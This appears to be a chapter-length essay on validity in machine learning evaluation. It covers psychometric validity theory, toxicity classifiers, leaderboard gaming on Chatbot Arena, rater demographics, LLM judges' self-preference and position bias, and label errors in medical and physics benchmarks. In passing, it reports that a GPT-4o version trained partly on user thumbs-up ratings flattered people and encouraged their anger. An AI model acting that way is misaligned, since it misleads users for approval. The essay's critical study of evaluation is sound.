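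Evaluators can sometimes avoid choosing a single weighting of false positives against false negatives by showing results for several. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* gives the consequences per 1,000 patients at thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%, so a cardiologist can look up the threshold closest to her own view. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest plotting net benefit against the threshold and labeling the threshold axis "preference". If one model has the highest net benefit at every threshold anyone considers reasonable, people can agree to use it without agreeing on the weighting. The curves for Models A and B cross at a threshold of 10%, so a hospital choosing between them would have to decide whether to follow its patients' preferences,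 its doctors' or its own.

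## Does validity testing remove the point of view, or carry one of its own?

Psychologists and educators have long argued about how to tell whether a test score means what its makers claim. In the past few years, several groups of researchers have proposed using their methods in machine learning. A validity check might catch a bad proxy label or a narrow choice of annotators before anyone acts on the score. But someone still has to choose what to compare the score with.

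### Tests without a trustworthy criterion

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what researchers should investigate before publishing a psychological test. The familiar check was to correlate the scores with a criterion, such as a psychiatric diagnosis. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, pointed out that the criterion may be no better than the test. In their example, a psychologist investigates whether patients who count the dots in a printed figure are compulsively rigid, using a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. That may be no better a sign of rigidity than counting dots, so the disagreement doesn't show that the test is wrong. Similarly, when a toxicity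 model disagrees with three out of five crowd workers, the disagreement doesn't necessarily show that the model is wrong.

Cronbach and Meehl proposed judging a test by whether its scores fit a nomological network, their term for a theory of how the construct relates to other constructs and to things people can observe. If a test measures proneness to anxiety, for instance, high scorers should sweat more when told they have failed an exam, and their friends should rate them as tenser. The scores should also be unrelated to social class. Together, these results support one reading of the score and count against others, though none of them is the criterion by itself.

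People can even come to trust a measure more than the standard that first justified it. They originally trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot. Later they found that samples of the same material melt at nearly the same reading, and physicists developed a theory that explained why. Cronbach and Meehl thought that intelligence testing had developed in the same way. Psychologists first valued the Binet scale, an early intelligence test, because it agreed with teachers' judgments, but by 1955 Cronbach and Meehl would trust an IQ of 135 over three teachers who called the child stupid. The thermometer is the more convincing case because people can check a melting point whatever else they disagree about, whereas trusting the IQ score over the teachers requires accepting a theory of intelligence.

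Cronbach and Meehl acknowledged this dependence on theory. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean attacking people and another includes hidden hostility, the evidence that convinces the second that a test is valid will convince the first that it isn't. The same can happen with toxicity. Suppose a model's toxicity scores correlate at 0.4 with the amount of swearing in a comment. For someone whose definition makes toxicity independent of swearing, at least $0.4^2$, or 16%, of the variation in scores is contamination. Someone who considers swearing toxic in itself will take the same correlation as a sign that the model works.

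Machine learning researchers are borrowing this kind of validation from psychologists, who endorse it but often skip it. According to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychology researchers quantify construct validity with nomological networks, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes abandoning the networks and concentrating on how well scientific theories explain the evidence.

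### Messick and the consequences of testing

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, wanted validity to cover what people do with a score as well as what it means. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he argued that the traditional types of validity are aspects of a single judgment about whether the evidence supports an interpretation of a score and the actions based on it. One of his six aspects concerns the consequences of using the test.

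He identified two main ways a test can fail. It can leave out part of the construct, as a toxicity benchmark does if it contains slurs but no threats. It can also measure something outside the construct. A science exam written in difficult language also measures reading, so poor readers get scores that are too low.

For Messick, a harmful consequence counts against a test's validity only if one of these failures caused it, and otherwise it is a problem of social policy. Suppose a platform's toxicity model removes a larger share of Black users' comments than of White users'. If the scores rise in response to African American English itself, the model is measuring dialect as well as toxicity, and Messick would call the result invalid. If the removed comments are in fact toxic, the model is doing what its makers say it does, and any complaint is about the platform's rules.

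To tell these cases apart, someone has to decide whether a slur is toxic when members of the targeted group use it among themselves. Whoever defines toxicity therefore also decides which harms count as measurement errors. Messick likewise concluded that "validity judgments are value judgments". Skill in explaining mathematical ideas, he noted, is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of "mathematical power" as the US mathematics teachers' council defined it.

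Messick's remedy was to involve people with different values, who would propose rival explanations of the scores and alternatives to the test. An employer who wants more productive workers could train them instead of selecting them by exam, and a platform could give people who receive abuse better tools for blocking it. Some measurement specialists objected that adding values and social consequences overburdens the concept of validity. Messick replied that values had always been part of testing and that his framework only opened them to debate.

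### Does toxicity exist?

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines validity much more simply: a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. This definition does not consider the consequences of using the test.

The main argument for a causal definition of validity is that an instrument's readings can correlate strongly with something it doesn't measure. Height and weight correlate at about 0.8 among people in general, but a bathroom scale doesn't measure height. A perfect measure can also show no correlation. If every rod in a box is exactly one meter long, a flawless ruler gives the same reading each time, so the readings can't correlate with length.

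Accuracy is a measure of agreement, so the same argument applies to it. Suppose angry discussions contain both insults and exclamation marks. A model that only counts exclamation marks may match most of the reference labels without detecting any insults. The causal definition suggests testing for this by adding an insult to a comment, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the score changes. But the definition doesn't require the attribute to be the only cause of the scores, so a model that responds to both insults and dialect could satisfy it. Anyone worried about dialect would therefore have to test for it separately.

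For contested constructs, existence is the hard condition to meet. If "toxic" means "likely to make readers leave the discussion", an evaluator can observe whether they leave, although different readers will leave over different comments. If it means "against the platform's rules", the model's target changes whenever the company edits the rules. If it is a weighted total of insults, slurs and threats, it resembles socioeconomic status, which researchers compile from income, education and similar facts. An evaluator can check whether a model counts slurs correctly, but no experiment can establish how many insults equal a threat. Fairness raises the same problem, because a confusion matrix cannot show which of the competing criteria in the COMPAS dispute is the fair one.

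Under a strict reading of the causal definition, many evaluators could not claim to measure toxicity or fairness. Dropping the claim would be more honest than treating one company's rules as a fact of nature. But the company is likely to use the scores anyway, and people will still need a way to argue about them. Messick's account is more useful for contested constructs, while the causal definition is better for detecting models that get the right answer from irrelevant cues.

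### How the theory reached machine learning

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) argue for borrowing validity theory. They point out that computer systems often use observable data to infer constructs nobody can observe, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. They think many of the harms that researchers discuss as unfairness come from a mismatch between the construct and how it is measured, as when a system predicts medical costs to find sick patients.

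They also describe fairness as an essentially contested construct, borrowing a term from the philosopher W. B. Gallie. People disagree about what fairness means because they hold different values. ProPublica's and Northpointe's formulas, for example, reflected different ideas of what a court owes to defendants. Validity theory can't settle that disagreement, but it can stop either side from presenting its formula as neutral.

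Raji and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, criticized the use of benchmarks such as ImageNet as measures of general ability. To have content validity, a test has to sample from a defined range of tasks, and general ability has no defined range. In practice, the tasks that a benchmark's makers found interesting or easy to collect stand in for general ability. Raji and colleagues recommend using benchmarks to support claims about specific tasks.

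In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and colleagues (2022) ask whether an institution should build a predictive tool at all. They turn validity concepts into questions to discuss beforehand about whether the prediction task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. If the available records don't contain the outcome that a decision is supposed to depend on, a more accurate model of those records won't justify using the tool.

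These ideas had not become routine by 2025. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. Roughly half of the benchmarks tried to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear, agreed definition. A missing definition is arguably worse than a disputed one, because readers can't tell what theory they would have to accept in order to accept the score.

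Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, suggest starting with the claim someone wants to make. Fairly simple evidence can support a claim about something directly measurable, such as accuracy on a certain kind of question, but a claim about a construct needs much more. Their main example is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts.

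| Claim someone bases on a high GPQA score | Main evidence the claim needs |
|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences | The questions cover the subjects, and the result holds on similar tests |
| It can answer scientific questions in general | As above, and GPQA scores predict results on other exams, such as those in graduate programs |
| It can reason in general | As above, and GPQA scores agree with other tests of reasoning and don't merely reflect memorized knowledge |

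Under this approach, a benchmark that can't establish general reasoning may still be good evidence of how well a model answers chemistry questions. Broader claims are harder to support because they require a nomological network, and Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers don't yet have an explicit one. Even the narrowest claim relies on a standard set by experts, who chose which parts of biology, physics and chemistry to ask about. The team recommends checking how diverse those experts are.

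### The searcher as the standard

Some evaluators say explicitly whose judgment should count. For Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, it is the searcher's. They distinguish a search system's apparent effectiveness (its score on some evaluation) from its actual effectiveness (how well it does what people want). Most research tries to raise apparent effectiveness.

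In early web search evaluations at TREC, a long-running series of shared tests, several teams concluded that information about links between pages didn't help and might make results worse. Links later proved extremely helpful for searching the web. The evaluations were misleading because TREC's tasks and its definition of a relevant page did not reflect how people used the web.

Thomas and colleagues call a judgment "gold" if it comes from someone who knows the subject and had the need behind the search. Hired annotators are a cheaper substitute. If two groups of annotators disagree, comparing their judgments with gold ones can show which group is closer to what searchers think. Evaluators can also make a search engine worse on purpose, for example by adding irrelevant pages, and check that its score falls.

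Searchers are not perfectly reliable, however. In one study that Thomas and colleagues cite, people judging two nearly identical documents for the same search agreed with themselves only 76% to 85% of the time. Gold judgments come from the right people, but they can still measure the wrong thing if those people are asked the wrong question. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings from real users, along with other signals, when it developed a version of GPT-4o that turned out to flatter people and encourage their anger. Thomas and colleagues count those ratings as gold, but not as valid measures of what OpenAI wanted.

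Analysts also choose what to average over. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, experiment results differed by 20% depending on whether analysts averaged over interactions, sessions or people. Thomas and colleagues treat this difference mainly as a sign of unreliable sampling. The choice also affects how much each person's experience counts, since averaging over interactions gives someone who searches fifty times a day fifty times the weight of someone who searches once.

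The searcher's view leaves out other affected parties. An employer who looks up a job applicant may be satisfied with a page that contains a false accusation, while the applicant can't give a gold judgment because they didn't make the search. Thomas and colleagues also describe how Netflix optimized for clicks and failed to improve "the real target of subscriber retention". Retention is the company's goal, but a subscriber might prefer a service that is easy to leave.

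### One claim, three kinds of evidence

Suppose a platform announces that its model detects toxic comments. An evaluator who follows validity theory would want at least three kinds of evidence for this claim, each judged by its own standard.

| Evidence | Question | Who supplies the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the test comments cover the kinds of toxicity that the claim implies? | The policy staff who list the kinds |
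| Criterion | Do the model's flags match a separate measure of toxicity? | Moderators, annotators or targeted users, depending on whom the evaluator picks |
| Consequential | What happens to people once the platform uses the model? | Whoever decides which outcomes to track |

For the content evidence, the policy staff might list slurs, threats and open insults. People who receive a lot of abuse might add coded insults, which look harmless to everyone else. Suppose coded insults make up 20% of what these recipients consider toxic, and the model catches 90% of the other toxic content but no coded insults. Its recall is then 90% on a test set without coded insults and 72% on one that includes them in proportion.

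The evaluator could use the platform moderators' decisions as the criterion evidence. Suppose the moderators removed 100 comments from a sample and the model flagged 90 of them, for a recall of 90%. Targeted users might call 160 comments in the same sample toxic, and if the model flagged 80 of those, its recall would be 50%. Both results are correct, and asking a third group would give a third result without showing which of the first two to believe.

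Consequential evidence comes from what happens after launch. Managers may track complaints from advertisers, while users who were targets of abuse would rather know whether they receive less of it. People whose comments were removed would want to know how many appeals succeeded. A model could reduce complaints and abuse while wrongly silencing some of the people it was meant to protect.

Outcomes like these can override a good accuracy score. *The Politics of Machine-Learning Evaluation* (Hansen and Luitse, 2024) describes a news recommendation system that editors decided not to use, more because they felt responsible for protecting the public interest than because it predicted poorly. A measure of how well the system predicted readers' choices didn't cover that responsibility. The editors' standard was itself a point of view, and some readers might have preferred the recommendations.

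### When an institution's own records are the criterion

The outcome used to test predictive validity often comes from the records of the institution that uses the tool, like the bills that the health score predicted well. Predictive validity can therefore sound more objective than it is, because the evaluator makes a prediction and waits to see what happens.

The problem becomes circular once the tool influences the records. Suppose moderators review only the comments that the model flags. In a year it flags 700 of 10,000 comments, and the moderators remove 600. Nobody looks at the other 9,300, so the records show no toxic comments among them. According to the records,

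$$\text{recall} = \frac{600}{600 + 0} = 100\%.$$

The procedure produces the zero. If the moderators would have removed 400 of the unflagged comments, true recall is 60%, but the records will show 100% as long as the platform works this way. Training the next model on those records would teach it to miss the same comments.

The platform can partly break this circle by sending the moderators a random sample of unflagged comments. In a sample of 500, they would find about 22 that they want to remove, enough to show that the model is missing many. But they would still miss coded insults they don't recognize, so the platform also needs people who apply a different standard.

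Hansen and Luitse summarize Grill's argument in *Constructing Certainty in Machine Learning* (2022) as the production of certainty through accuracy measurements. On this view, a test both reports how well a model works and makes people confident enough to use it. Buyers who treat a result such as "95% accurate on last year's scans" as a reason to buy the software are assuming that future scans will resemble the test set.

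This is a convincing account of why scores have such influence, but confidence in a model doesn't always make it perform well. For the five AI tools in the hospital study described earlier, a separate source of labels undid the certainty their high published scores had created. Grill's argument is most worrying where no such source exists, as in the moderation example, because the model's own decisions then help produce the evidence of its success.

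### What validity arguments achieve

Validity testing can remove some errors from a score using evidence that people with different values can all accept. If a toxicity score rises sharply whenever a commenter mentions being Muslim, the model fails under almost any definition of toxicity that people would defend in public. The TREC evaluations were wrong about links by any ordinary web user's standards.

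When people disagree about the construct itself, a validity argument gives them specific claims to dispute. Cronbach and Meehl held that researchers must state their theory clearly enough for others to accept or reject it, and that anyone who rejects it must revalidate the test for their own purposes. Salaudeen and colleagues likewise expect outside researchers, regulators and civil society groups to challenge developers' claims with evaluations of their own.

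The platform could, for example, replace "this model detects toxic comments" with "in a sample of English comments from last year, this model flagged 90% of those our moderators removed". Targeted users could then object that the sample contains no coded insults, or relabel it themselves and publish the 50% figure. They could say little against the original claim except that the model doesn't work for them.

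They can do this only if they have access to the comments and the model's outputs. Thomas and colleagues warn that opaque metrics are hard for outsiders to validate and make failures hard to diagnose. If a company chooses the definition, the moderators and the sample and keeps them all private, it can publish a validity argument that meets every formal requirement but that nobody else can test.

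## Whose judgement do evaluations of language models encode?

An evaluator can check a toxicity classifier's yes-or-no answer against a stored label. But a language model can write a good cover letter or explain a rash in many acceptable ways, so evaluators often have no stored answer to compare the reply with and have to rely on judgments of its quality. Developers mostly get these judgments from public votes, ratings by paid participants, rubrics written by experts, and verdicts from other language models.

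### Public votes

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, became the most influential public leaderboard for language models. Anyone can type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a method that also ranks players in sports and online games. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are two models' scores on the usual chess-style scale, then, leaving ties aside,

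$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes. The method accounts for the strength of each opponent, so it can rank two models that have never been compared directly.

Visitors to the site write the prompts and vote, so the people who use it most have the most influence over what it tests and which models win.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined data on about two million of these contests and 243 models. They found that the site had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. To see how much this practice could raise a score, the team submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other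 models ranked between them.

That 17-point gap is within the margin of error, which was about 20 points either way for each copy. But a company that can choose which score to publish will publish the higher one. If it submits 27 identical copies, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 10 points, the best copy will on average score about 20 points too high. Versions that differ in quality can produce larger gains, although the paper gives inconsistent figures for its simulation (about 100 points from 10 versions in one place, about 50 points from 20 in another). Part of that gain would be genuine, because the company also learns which version voters prefer.

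Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. However, anyone who is allowed to submit a model twice can easily repeat their experiment with identical copies.

Companies can also train their models on what visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data. When the team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A high rank may therefore partly reflect how well a company has fitted its model to Arena's visitors.

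### Paid raters

In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues paid a deliberately chosen group of 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 language models for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Participants wrote their own prompts, saw up to four replies, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The researchers asked each participant for two conversations on any subject, two about the participant's values and two about something controversial. They ranked the models by how often each one's replies outscored the others'.

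The ranking depended on who the participants were, which is still instructive even though the models are long out of date. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. The ranking also varied by topic. One model did well on controversial subjects and poorly in unguided conversation, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Some of this variation is noise, since rankings also differed a good deal between random samples of 100 participants.

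When Kirk and colleagues applied their ranking method to votes from Chatbot Arena, OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly higher than they had in PRISM. The team suggests that Arena users ask more about coding and practical tasks, while PRISM participants asked more about culture and controversy. The two leaderboards therefore differ in both questions and raters, and comparing them can't separate the effects of each on the rankings.

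A simulation in the same study bears more directly on who should do the rating. The researchers drew small panels from the US participants, let each panel choose its favorite model, and checked how everyone else had rated that model. Panels of men tended to choose models that suited other participants less well. Compared with representative panels of 100, panels of 100 White participants chose models that suited the population as a whole slightly better but suited people who were not White less well.

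A US participant who saw the most popular model alongside three others chosen at random had only a 45% chance of picking it, so most people would still have preferred a different one. PRISM's participants all spoke English and worked through one online platform, and the sample leans White, Western and educated. The researchers also told the models to keep replies to 50 words, so the ratings are weak evidence about long answers.

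### Rubrics written by experts

Popularity is a poor guide to the quality of medical advice, because a patient may like a reassuring reply that overlooks an emergency. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) instead scores replies in medical conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion covers one expectation, such as factual accuracy or telling the patient to seek urgent care, and carries positive or negative points. A human expert or another model checks whether the reply meets each criterion.

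An invented example shows how much a rubric's points matter. A patient describes chest pain, and a physician gives 10 points for recommending emergency care, 4 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 3 for using plain language. Reply X recommends emergency care but uses a lot of jargon and asks no questions. Reply Y asks in plain language how long the pain has lasted but doesn't mention emergency care.

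| Points for recommending emergency care | Reply X | Reply Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10/17 = 59% | 7/17 = 41% |
| 5 | 5/12 = 42% | 7/12 = 58% |

Two graders could agree on which criteria each reply meets and still need the points the author assigned to those criteria to say which reply is better. *JudgeProfile* (2026) provides evidence of this pattern. People compared pairs of replies both on single attributes and overall. Pairs of raters agreed in 1,003 of 1,087 comparisons of single attributes (92%), but in only 246 of 396 judgments of the overall winner (62%). The researchers had selected 21 of the 23 cases for disagreement, so agreement on the overall winner is probably higher in ordinary cases.

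A rubric makes grading more consistent partly because its author decides in advance how much each criterion counts. That is reasonable for chest pain, where physicians know far better than patients what happens if someone stays at home. It is less reasonable when the question is how much detail to give about a frightening diagnosis, or whether to mention the cost of a test, because patients can have good reasons to weigh these differently from their doctors.

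Experts also read the same rules differently. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners graded essays from the Thai bar exam. On the contested essays, two examiners' marks fell in one band and the third's in another. Of 26 language models that graded the same essays, 22 graded like the two and only one came close to the third. If the exam board replaced the panel with these models, the dissent of one expert in three would almost disappear from the marks, and the result would look like a consensus.

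### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that grades other models' outputs, either by scoring a reply or by choosing the better of two. LLM judges are popular because they can grade thousands of replies quickly and cheaply. Their judgements depend on their training, which draws on text and ratings from many people.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested whose ratings such judges come closest to. They gave 23 models with downloadable weights the same texts that human annotators had rated on five-point scales for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy. For each text they took the probability that the model assigned to each rating, $p$, and compared it with the ratings from one group of annotators, $q$:

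$$s(p,q) = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\Big|\sum_{j \le k} p_j - \sum_{j \le k} q_j\Big|.$$

The sum measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one set of ratings into the other. A score of 1 means the two sets match perfectly, and 0 means they are at opposite ends of the scale.

This score can detect differences between groups that have the same average rating. Four men rated the offensiveness of one comment in the data 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5, so both groups average 2.5. A judge that reproduced the men's ratings exactly would score 1 for the men and 0.75 for the women.

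Without any instruction about identity, the judges' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators, and about equally close to those of men and women. The average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models, which have learned only to predict text, and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. The smaller gap equals moving about 19% of the ratings by one step on the scale. The difference is modest, and the comparison uses only about six human ratings per text, while DICES has 60 or more. The study covers three tasks in English.

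Telling instruction-tuned judges whose view to take made their ratings match some groups less closely. Asking them to rate as a Black annotator lowered their match with Black annotators by 0.033 on average, and by 0.074 for offensiveness. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than annotators as a whole did, but the instruction raised the judges' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 higher than everyone's, yet asking for a woman's view raised the judges' ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators found emails slightly less polite than average, but judges asked for an Asian annotator's view rated them as more polite. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret these shifts as stereotypes of the groups. The base models moved closer to every racial and gender group when given its profile, so the problem seems to arise in the later training.

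The demographic pattern may be weaker on other tasks. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which compares models' and people's judgements of what is legally reasonable, reports that strong alignment with a particular demographic group is fairly rare on individual questions. Small shifts in the same direction could still add up over many questions.

Judges can also favor models like themselves. A strong model often wins whoever judges it, so frequent wins under a judge from its own family don't by themselves show favoritism. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) therefore kept the model that wrote the reply fixed and changed only the judge, using four older families of open models. In every family, judges favored their own family's replies more than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Much of the effect was associated with the probability the judge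 assigned to the text, which suggests that judges favor writing that resembles their own.

The order of the replies mattered even more. Swapping the two replies changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Random inconsistency can't easily explain this, because a judge that ignored position would reverse itself at most half the time. An evaluator can run each comparison in both orders and look for contradictions, but that doesn't remove a preference for models from the judge's own family. The outcomes from other panels differed from those of a panel balanced between families in 18.5% of comparisons.

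### When two answers are reasonable

Evaluators usually choose an LLM judge by checking how often it agrees with human raters. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) shows how this check can lead them to pick the wrong judge when a single rater considers more than one answer to an item reasonable. If only one answer is allowed, different raters and models may have different habits in choosing among the reasonable ones.

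Suppose human raters and two LLM judges decide whether each of 100 replies is toxic. The humans find 20 replies clearly toxic and 50 clearly harmless. They think either answer would be reasonable for the other 30, but answer "no" when forced to choose.

Judge A interprets all 100 replies exactly as the humans do, but answers "yes" when it has to choose on an ambiguous one. Judge B doesn't recognize ambiguity. It treats all 30 ambiguous replies as harmless and also gets 5 of the clear cases wrong.

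| How the evaluator compares judges with humans | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| One forced answer per reply | 70% | 95% |
| All the answers considered reasonable | 100% | 65% |
| Decisions to block any reply that could reasonably be called toxic | 100% | 65% |

The forced answers make Judge B look far better than Judge A, even though Judge A interprets the task as the humans do. If the company wants to block only replies that are clearly toxic, Judge B's agreement with the humans' decisions rises sharply to 95%, but Judge A's is still 100%.

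Guerdan and colleagues summarize such habits with one number, the probability that a rater who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one:

$$\beta = P(\text{positive answer is reasonable} \mid \text{rater chose negative}).$$

In the example, $\beta$ is 30/80, or 0.375, for the humans and zero for both judges. Comparing forced answers is most misleading when humans and judges differ in this way. In experiments on 11 rating tasks, estimates of $\beta$ varied widely between judges, from 0.1 to 0.53 when rating the fluency of summaries. Judges chosen by forced answers performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by sets of reasonable answers.

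The size of that loss is uncertain because the existing datasets contained only forced answers from humans. The researchers had to simulate which other answers people would have accepted, using a range of values for $\beta$ taken from the LLM judges. Human raters could be more or less flexible than those values imply. The worked example doesn't depend on the simulation. It shows that once people accept several answers, their forced choices no longer contain enough information to identify the judge that best matches what they would accept.

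### Labels made by models

Models now help write reference labels as well as grade answers against them. MedCalc-Bench tests whether a language model can read a patient's notes and calculate a standard medical score, such as the Glasgow Coma Scale. To label 11,000 cases cheaply, MedCalc-Bench used GPT-3.5 to match notes to questions and GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts, then computed the scores with ordinary code. A later model's accuracy on this test therefore depends partly on how well GPT-4 read the notes.

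Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked the 1,047 test cases. They had a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recalculate each score five times without seeing the original label, and kept answers on which the runs largely agreed. By this measure, at least 286 original labels (27.3%) were probably wrong. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently mistaken hemoglobin for albumin. In another, the code counted part of a coma score twice. Some questions had no valid answer. One asked for a high-blood-sugar correction for a patient with low blood sugar.

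So far the comparison was only between two models' labels. Three physicians on the team then worked through 50 cases in which the old and new labels differed greatly, usually without seeing either label. Their answers matched 37 of the new labels and 10 of the old ones. These were the most contested cases, so the original labels are right much more often overall than 10 times in 50. Even if every label that the check did not flag was correct, the team estimates that 19.8% of the original test labels were wrong, compared with at most 9.2% of the new ones.

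A single physician reviewed each case, so the study couldn't measure how often physicians would have disagreed. They could have disagreed about many of the notes, which described several weeks of illness without specifying the day for which to calculate the score. Guidelines also change. For a patient taking 70 mg of methadone a day, older US guidance converts the dose to 840 mg of morphine and current guidance converts it to 329 mg. GPT-4's choice of guideline can't have been wrong if the question didn't specify one.

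Wrong labels can also affect the models trained on them. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, one on the original labels and one on the new ones, and scored both against the new test labels. The copy trained on the new labels scored 71.4%, and the other scored 62.6%. The comparison favors the copy trained on the new labels, because the same Gemini procedure produced both its training labels and the test labels, but it does show that the choice of labels changed what the model learned.

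### When the model is right and the label is wrong

The MedCalc-Bench review treats a label as an estimate of a true answer that nobody observes directly. A test score measures agreement with the label, but users usually care whether the model gives the true answer. Agreement with the labels is close to agreement with the true answers only while labels are much more reliable than models.

Suppose a model is right with probability $a$ and a label with probability $r$, their errors are independent, and two wrong answers never coincide, which is nearly true of long numerical answers. The measured score is then $ar$, and the share of apparent model errors in which the model is right and only the label is wrong is

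$$\frac{a(1-r)}{1-ar}.$$

With labels that are 90% correct, this gives:

| True accuracy of the model | Measured score | Apparent errors in which only the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 13% |
| 90% | 81% | 47% |
| 98% | 88% | 83% |

The labels are equally good in every row. An evaluator can reasonably assume that a mismatch with the label is the model's mistake when the model is weak, but that assumption is usually false when the model is very strong.

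In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review answers that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong. On the three benchmarks that draw on public exercises and exams, the physicists attributed only 4 of 152 cases to the model's mistakes and the rest to faulty questions, reference solutions or grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the reference answer was written as $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is equal.

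After the physicists' review, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics questions in a test called Humanity's Last Exam. Nearly all of the rise comes from removing questions. The physicists kept only 116 of the 202, and the model averaged about 95 correct answers before the review and 91 after it. The result is more striking on a benchmark about the theory of solids and liquids, where the same model's correct answers rose from about 31 to 43. The team kept 49 of that benchmark's 50 questions after repairing 29 of them.

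The reviewers also looked at the models' responses, which helps them find mistakes but could lead them to accept a persuasive wrong answer. On four of the six benchmarks, they checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. They therefore couldn't find errors that the model shared with the reference solution, so the review was much more likely to raise the model's score than to lower it.

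*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics, each with a numerical answer that is hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 of the 50 right. Several of its answers were first counted as wrong but turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the experts' solutions. If four such errors had gone unnoticed, the same answers would have scored 90% instead of 98%, and the missing points would have looked like limits of the model.

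The physicists could change their minds because a calculation can be checked step by step, whoever did it first. So it is fairly clear what it means for a model to outdo the people who wrote its labels. There is no such check for a joke that a model labels offensive but every annotator found harmless. The model might be predicting the reaction of people who weren't on the panel, and an evaluator could ask them. Without some standard beyond the original annotators, a model can differ from them but can't be more accurate than they are.

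Many tasks mix the two situations. In MedCalc-Bench, a physician can verify that GPT-4 confused hemoglobin with albumin, but must judge which day of a long illness the question refers to. Ye and colleagues define the true answer as the one a conscientious physician would give. That definition is sensible for matters of judgment, but taken literally, it would count a physician's arithmetic mistake as the truth even when the answer can be verified.

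### How the test is run

Even when the questions are fixed, evaluators decide what tools a model may use, how to grade it and how many attempts it gets. In TheoPhysEval, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 98% to 92% without internet access. The higher score matters to a physicist who would let the model search the literature, and the lower one to someone who wants to know what it can do from memory and calculation.

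Set-up can matter far more than that. The published score for GPT-5.6 Sol on CritPt, a set of research-level physics challenges, was 32.3%. Ansari and colleagues got 82.6% on 56 of the 70 challenges before changing the wording of any question. They used a different grading procedure and their own reference solutions, because the official ones aren't public. The 14 missing challenges can't account for the whole 50-point gap, because even if the model had failed all of them, its score would have been 66%.

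In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these ARC Prize figures in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". A standard set-up tests every developer's model in the same way, but may hold back a model that works best with different tools. An adapted set-up is closer to what developers can achieve when they build a product around the model.

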